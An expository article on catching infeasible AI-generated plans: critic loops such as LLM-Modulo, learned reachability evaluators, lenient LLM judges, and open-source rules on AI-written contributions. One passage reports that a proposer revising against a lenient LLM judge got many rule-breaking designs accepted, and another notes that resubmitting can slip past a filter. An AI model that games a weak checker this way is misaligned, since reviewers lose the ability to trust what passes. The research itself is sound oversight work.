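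Curl's maintainers don't have the final say on vulnerability reports, either. Curl belongs to an international programme that assigns identification numbers to vulnerabilities. The programme has an appeals process, so if the project refuses a number to a real vulnerability, someone else can assign one. Stenberg says this is why the team decided against dismissing all minor reports. An engineer who rejects a manager's AI-written plan usually has no independent body to appeal to, so the manager who proposed the plan may also decide whether the objection counts.

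## What makes infeasible plans cheaper to catch?

The maintainers of curl have already spent hours on a report by the time anyone appeals their decision. Most ways of saving that time are meant to catch an infeasible plan sooner, ideally before a person reads it.

### A checker in the loop

One way to catch infeasible plans with less effort is to put a validator between the model and the reader. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, and a set of checking programs, called critics, test it. One critic might check the format, another the budget, and another whether each step is possible. If any critic finds a fault, the software sends the fault back to the model with the original request, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the plan passes every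 check or the software reaches a limit on rounds.

For example, if the model writes "drive, load, unload" for the delivery to London, the validator reports that the loading step fails, and the model can move that step to the front. The feedback can also be as brief as "try again" or as detailed as a list of every fault with suggested repairs.

With the validator VAL in the loop, the success rate in Blocksworld reached 82% within 15 rounds, compared with about 34% for GPT-4 alone. On a version with misleading names, the success rate with VAL was only about 10%, because the models rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) then tested the loop on four scheduling benchmarks, with up to ten rounds per task.

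| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel bookings | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Routes between cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so any plan that passed them was correct by definition. Of the 180 travel requests, GPT-4o alone answered 15 correctly and could have returned as many as 165 faulty itineraries. With the critics, it returned 43 correct itineraries and nothing for the other 137 requests. For a reviewer, having no faulty itineraries to read matters more than the additional correct ones.

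The improvement depends on a reliable checker, since asking a model to criticise its own work is much less effective. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, compares the two approaches. In Blocksworld, self-criticism raised GPT-4's success rate from 40% to 55%, while an external checker raised it to 87%. In graph colouring, where connected points in a network must have different colours, self-criticism lowered the rate from 16% to 2%, while an external checker raised it from 16% to 38%. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the model failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

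Current models solve many more tasks on the first attempt than these older ones, so the loop probably improves their success rates less. But a plan that breaks one of the checked rules can't get through, however weak the model that wrote it.

The content of the checker's feedback also matters. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested two small models on 50 text-based games, with at most four model calls per game. Feedback that gave the failure's location, the value the checker found and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 42 to 44 percentage points over raw error messages. Without the alternatives, most of the gain disappeared. Naming the first failing step may therefore not be enough for a weak model, though a list of permitted moves also gives away part of the answer.

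### What the checker doesn't know

Somebody has to write the rules that the checker applies. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that an expert do this once for each kind of task, starting from a language model's draft. This seems realistic when the rules are already written down. Gundawar and colleagues found that, after minor corrections, critics written by GPT-4-Turbo worked as well as the benchmark's own.

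A checker can't catch violations of a rule it doesn't include. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to a building's structure and a physics simulator accepts or rejects the design. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the proposer, 91% of designs passed the simulator's checks, but about half of those broke a rule on beam proportions that the researchers had left out of the loop. After they added the rule, only 62% of designs passed, but the share that also passed the separate earthquake, wind and beam checks rose from 36% to 45%.

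The loop also never shows that a task is infeasible. For the delivery without a road, the validator would reject every plan until the rounds ran out, and the user would learn only that the model hadn't found a plan. A solvable task can end the same way. On the hardest route-planning tasks, with ten cities, GPT-4o with critics solved 6 of 200. The benchmark's designers meant these tasks to be solvable, so the other 194 failures weren't evidence of impossibility. Once someone has written the formal model, though, a planning program can try to prove a task infeasible by searching the model exhaustively or looking for a certificate of unsolvability.

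### Learning which targets are out of reach

Zhao and colleagues use a small neural network, called an evaluator, instead of handwritten rules. They add it to an agent that plans by imagining future states. The evaluator learns how many steps the agent needs to reach an imagined target, so the agent can discard targets it is unlikely to reach.

Let $D(s, g)$ be the estimated number of steps from state $s$ to target $g$. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$, the evaluator updates its estimate:

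$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g).$$

$D(s', g)$ is zero if $s'$ satisfies the target and infinite if the attempt ends in $s'$ without reaching the target. In the delivery without a road, the truck can only load and unload the package in Paris. The estimate for "package on the ground" is then one more than the estimate for "package on the truck", and vice versa. No finite numbers satisfy both conditions, so the estimates keep growing, which marks London as unreachable.

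The evaluator predicts a probability for each number of steps up to a maximum, which was 16 in the experiments. This lets it estimate the chance of arriving within any shorter deadline. But its last category includes all distances of 16 steps or more, so it can't distinguish a distant target from an impossible one.

An evaluator trained only on targets the agent had reached would have no examples of impossible ones, much like a language model trained only on solvable problems. Zhao and colleagues therefore take the agent's real steps and replace the target it was aiming for with another. Half of these substitute targets come from the same attempt, a quarter come from other attempts at the same task, and a quarter are generated by the agent. For example, in the game where an agent can't put down its sword, pairing states from different attempts teaches the evaluator that an agent with only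 the sword can never reach a state with only a shield.

The researchers ran eight sets of experiments in small grid worlds, where they could calculate exactly which targets were reachable. In one of them, about 3% of the imagined targets were states that could not exist, and about 5% were real states the agent could no longer reach. With the evaluator, agents estimated feasibility more accurately and based fewer plans on impossible targets. They also did better on grids they had not trained on.

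These were small game-playing agents, not language models, and in that experiment they trained for 1.5 million steps. Nobody can attempt an office move often enough to train an evaluator this way. The method seems more practical for robots and software agents, which can practise in simulation. The evaluator's estimates also reflect the agent's current skills, so a better agent may still be able to reach a rejected target.

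### Can one model catch another's infeasible plan?

When there are no written rules or simulator to check a plan against, the obvious checker is another language model. Recent tests suggest that such reviewers are usually too lenient. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label each step of more than 300 runs by computer-use agents. The labellers noted which part of the task the agent was attempting and whether that part was feasible. One infeasible part, for example, required a menu option that did not exist.

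The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to do the same. On a feasibility measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting scored 61.9 out of 100, while people scored 91.6. It labelled 5.1% of the cases infeasible, compared with 15.3% in the human labels, so even if all its infeasible labels were correct, it caught only about a third of the infeasible cases. With reasoning switched off it labelled 9.7% infeasible, so more reasoning made it more lenient.

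Some of the gap may come from ambiguity, because an option that seems to be missing could be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. The human labellers also agreed less often about feasibility than about which part of the task the agent was attempting. But they agreed with one another much more than the model agreed with them.

A lenient reviewer can do more damage inside a loop, because the proposer keeps revising until something passes. Jiang and colleagues replaced their physics simulator with a language model that saw the building rules and the design but no simulation results. The system then reported success on 49% of tasks, but the simulator confirmed only 21%, so 58% of the accepted designs broke a rule. With a stronger judge the share was still 57%, and the better model didn't make up for the missing results. Because neither judge saw simulation results, the experiment doesn't show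 that language models are bad at reading them.

Having a correct answer to compare with helps a model judge plans. Sun and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's judgments of agents' plans agreed with people's 92% of the time when it had a reference answer and 81% when it didn't. But a reviewer in an office rarely has a correct plan to compare with, and no correct plan exists for an infeasible task.

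The question put to the judge can matter as much as the model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a system had denied a request. Many requests had been denied for several reasons, so an explanation could name a real reason and still give useless advice, because fixing that one problem would not get the request approved. When three judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark, and their marks barely separated good advice from bad. They did better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna ranked good advice above bad 97% of the time with this question, up from 62% with the first. The weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, improved only from 56% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

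Yang and Wang's short feasibility question helped Claude Opus 5 in a similar way. When a model reviews a plan, "Will these steps alone reach the goal?" is probably a better question to ask it than "Is this plan correct?"

### How much work does a filter save?

An imperfect reviewer can still be useful as a filter. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 plans are infeasible, and the reviewer flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest.

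| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible plans | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Feasible plans | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Of the 69 plans that pass the filter, 6 (8.7%) are infeasible, compared with 30% before filtering. The filter also stops 7 good plans. If it flagged only a third of the infeasible plans, as in the most favourable reading of the GPT-5.6 Sol result, 20 of them would get through, even if it never flagged a good plan.

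How much time the filter saves depends on what happens to the flagged plans. At two hours each, reviewing all 100 plans takes 200 hours, and reviewing only the 69 that were not flagged takes 138. But reviewing all 31 flagged plans in full to rescue the 7 good ones brings the total back to 200 hours. If each flag instead names a specific fault, such as "there is no road from Paris to London", a reviewer can confirm or dismiss it in ten minutes. Checking the flags then takes about 5 hours, and fully reviewing the 7 rescued plans takes 14. The total is about 157 hours, so the filter saves about a fifth of the work without losing a good plan.

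A filter becomes less useful as the planner improves. If only 2 of the 100 plans were infeasible, the same filter would still flag about 11. About six out of seven flags would be wrong, so reviewers would soon have good reason to ignore them.

Resubmission is a bigger problem. The filter misses 20% of infeasible plans, so someone who keeps submitting new versions of an impossible plan will eventually get one through. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is

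$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

A validator with the right rules would reject all five. An organisation that relies on a less dependable filter should therefore keep a record of earlier rejections and check what changed in the new version.

### Plans written to be checked

To make a plan easier to check, reviewers can also ask that it begin with its assumptions, the constraint it comes closest to breaking, and the test that could rule it out with the least effort. For the 40-terabyte data transfer, the beginning might read: "This plan assumes uncompressed data and one 1-gigabit link. The transfer takes at least 88.9 hours, and the deadline is 48 hours. The first step is to confirm the total size of the files."

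Jiang and colleagues express this kind of comparison as a margin, which for an upper limit is

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{limit} - \text{demand}}{|\text{limit}|}.$$

The data transfer has a margin of $(48 - 88.9)/48$, or about −85%. Their system calculates a margin for every constraint and uses the lowest to determine whether the design is acceptable. If a plan is infeasible, a proposer required to report its lowest margin must either admit that the plan fails or give a false number, which a reviewer can check in a minute.

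A well-chosen first test can also save simulations. For each layout, the building system can choose from 45 column sizes, and it simulates the thickest first. If thicker columns never make a building less likely to pass, a failure at that size rules out the other 44, so the system can change the layout without simulating them. But thicker columns often made designs break the beam rule, so although this test is decisive for strength, it may be misleading for proportions.

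A weakness of this format is that the model selects what goes at the top, so it may report a comfortable budget and leave out the missing truck.

Lim and colleagues' small experiment suggested that a popular format isn't necessarily helpful either. The content probably matters more than the format. Ray and Goyal found that their models did almost equally well whether they received the same repair information as ordinary prose or as structured data. They tested feedback to models, so human reviewers might respond differently.

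Mathematics has the most complete version of this idea. Because the rules of proof are fully written down, Lean can check every step of a formal proof, and the reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the author's claim. No program can check a kitchen renovation plan this completely, because none contains all the facts about the plumbing, the neighbours and the plumber's calendar.

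### Making the proposer do some of the work

Open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, have tried many ways of shifting the burden of checking back to the sender. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collected the rules on AI-assisted contributions that 67 projects and communities had published by February 2026. The table shows some of these rules and how each may make contributing harder for an honest newcomer. In the table, a "pull request" is a proposed change to a project's code.

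| Rule | Example | Possible cost to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Security reports need a working demonstration | llama.cpp | A real but unproven lead doesn't get a hearing |
| New contributors can have only a few pull requests open at once | Jaeger | Good work waits in a queue |
| Maintainers must agree that a problem needs solving before anyone submits a solution | PyTorch | A quick, unsolicited fix is no longer welcome |
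| Outsiders can't submit pull requests | tldraw | No direct way to contribute code |
| An existing participant must vouch for the sender | Projects using Vouch | Someone without contacts is shut out |
| Valid reports earn no money | curl | Careful unpaid work is harder to justify |

The companies that host these projects and their bug reports have changed their rules too. In February 2026, GitHub (2026), the largest of the code-hosting sites, described a setting that lets projects limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off. In June, GitHub added an optional cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, with a list of trusted people who are exempt. Its competitor Codeberg banned contributions generated by language models. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, and Google both suspended some of their channels for vulnerability reports,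 according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*

There is much less evidence on whether the rules work. Yang and colleagues studied the content of the rules but did not measure their effects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as AI slop, in 76 of 10,000 popular projects. The monthly number was 342 in May 2026, 327 in June and 335 in July, so GitHub's cap had no visible effect in its first six weeks. This is weak evidence, because the cap was optional and the study doesn't record which projects used it.

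Capping how many submissions a person can have open may not achieve much. In the same data, 1,074 people sent the 1,786 pull requests, and the typical sender had opened just one. A cap only restricts people who send many, and it doesn't stop several people from each submitting the same impossible plan once.

The evidence for requiring demonstrations is stronger. Liu and colleagues analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. When a reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, the odds that maintainers confirmed it were 2.25 times as high. There was no such difference when reporters used AI to write the report. This doesn't prove that requiring a demonstration improves reports, because people who reproduce a bug are more likely to have found a real one. Maintainers still have to check the demonstrations, since they rejected 24% of those made with AI, compared with 5% of the others.

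The researchers also submitted 53 of their own reports on bugs that AI had discovered. They reproduced each problem, checked the AI's claims and took responsibility for answering questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 (70%), compared with 26% of the reports in the main dataset. The comparison overstates how much the rules help, because the researchers specialize in security and chose which bugs to report. Still, it shows that reports of AI-discovered bugs can be worth reading when somebody checks them first.

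A refundable deposit would make careless submissions cost money. Suppose a project pays \$500 for a valid report and keeps a \$30 deposit if the report is invalid. Someone whose reports are right 5% of the time would expect to gain \$25 in rewards and lose \$28.50 in deposits, a net loss of \$3.50 per report. Someone who is right 70% of the time would expect to gain \$350 and lose \$9. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that people know how reliable they are. A deposit wouldn't deter someone who believes everything the model writes. Without a reward, even the careful reporter would lose \$9 per report on average. A project that keeps the deposits also has a financial reason to reject reports.

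All of these rules are hardest on people with no track record. The programming-language project Zig bans AI-generated contributions altogether. According to *You can contribute if you* (2026), the project sees reviewing someone's first pull request as an investment in a person who may become a regular contributor. If a model wrote the code, the maintainers spend the same time but learn little about the person. Rejecting contributions from outsiders saves that time, but *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) asks whether a project can then still replace the people who leave.

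Some projects try to distinguish genuine newcomers from nuisance contributors. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes plans to lift the caps automatically for people who have an older account or have already had a pull request accepted. That would spare maintainers the work of keeping lists, but the caps would still apply to genuine beginners, who have neither. Six projects, including the web browser Firefox, instead reserve some easy tasks for first-time contributors, so beginners can earn trust with work that is quick to check.
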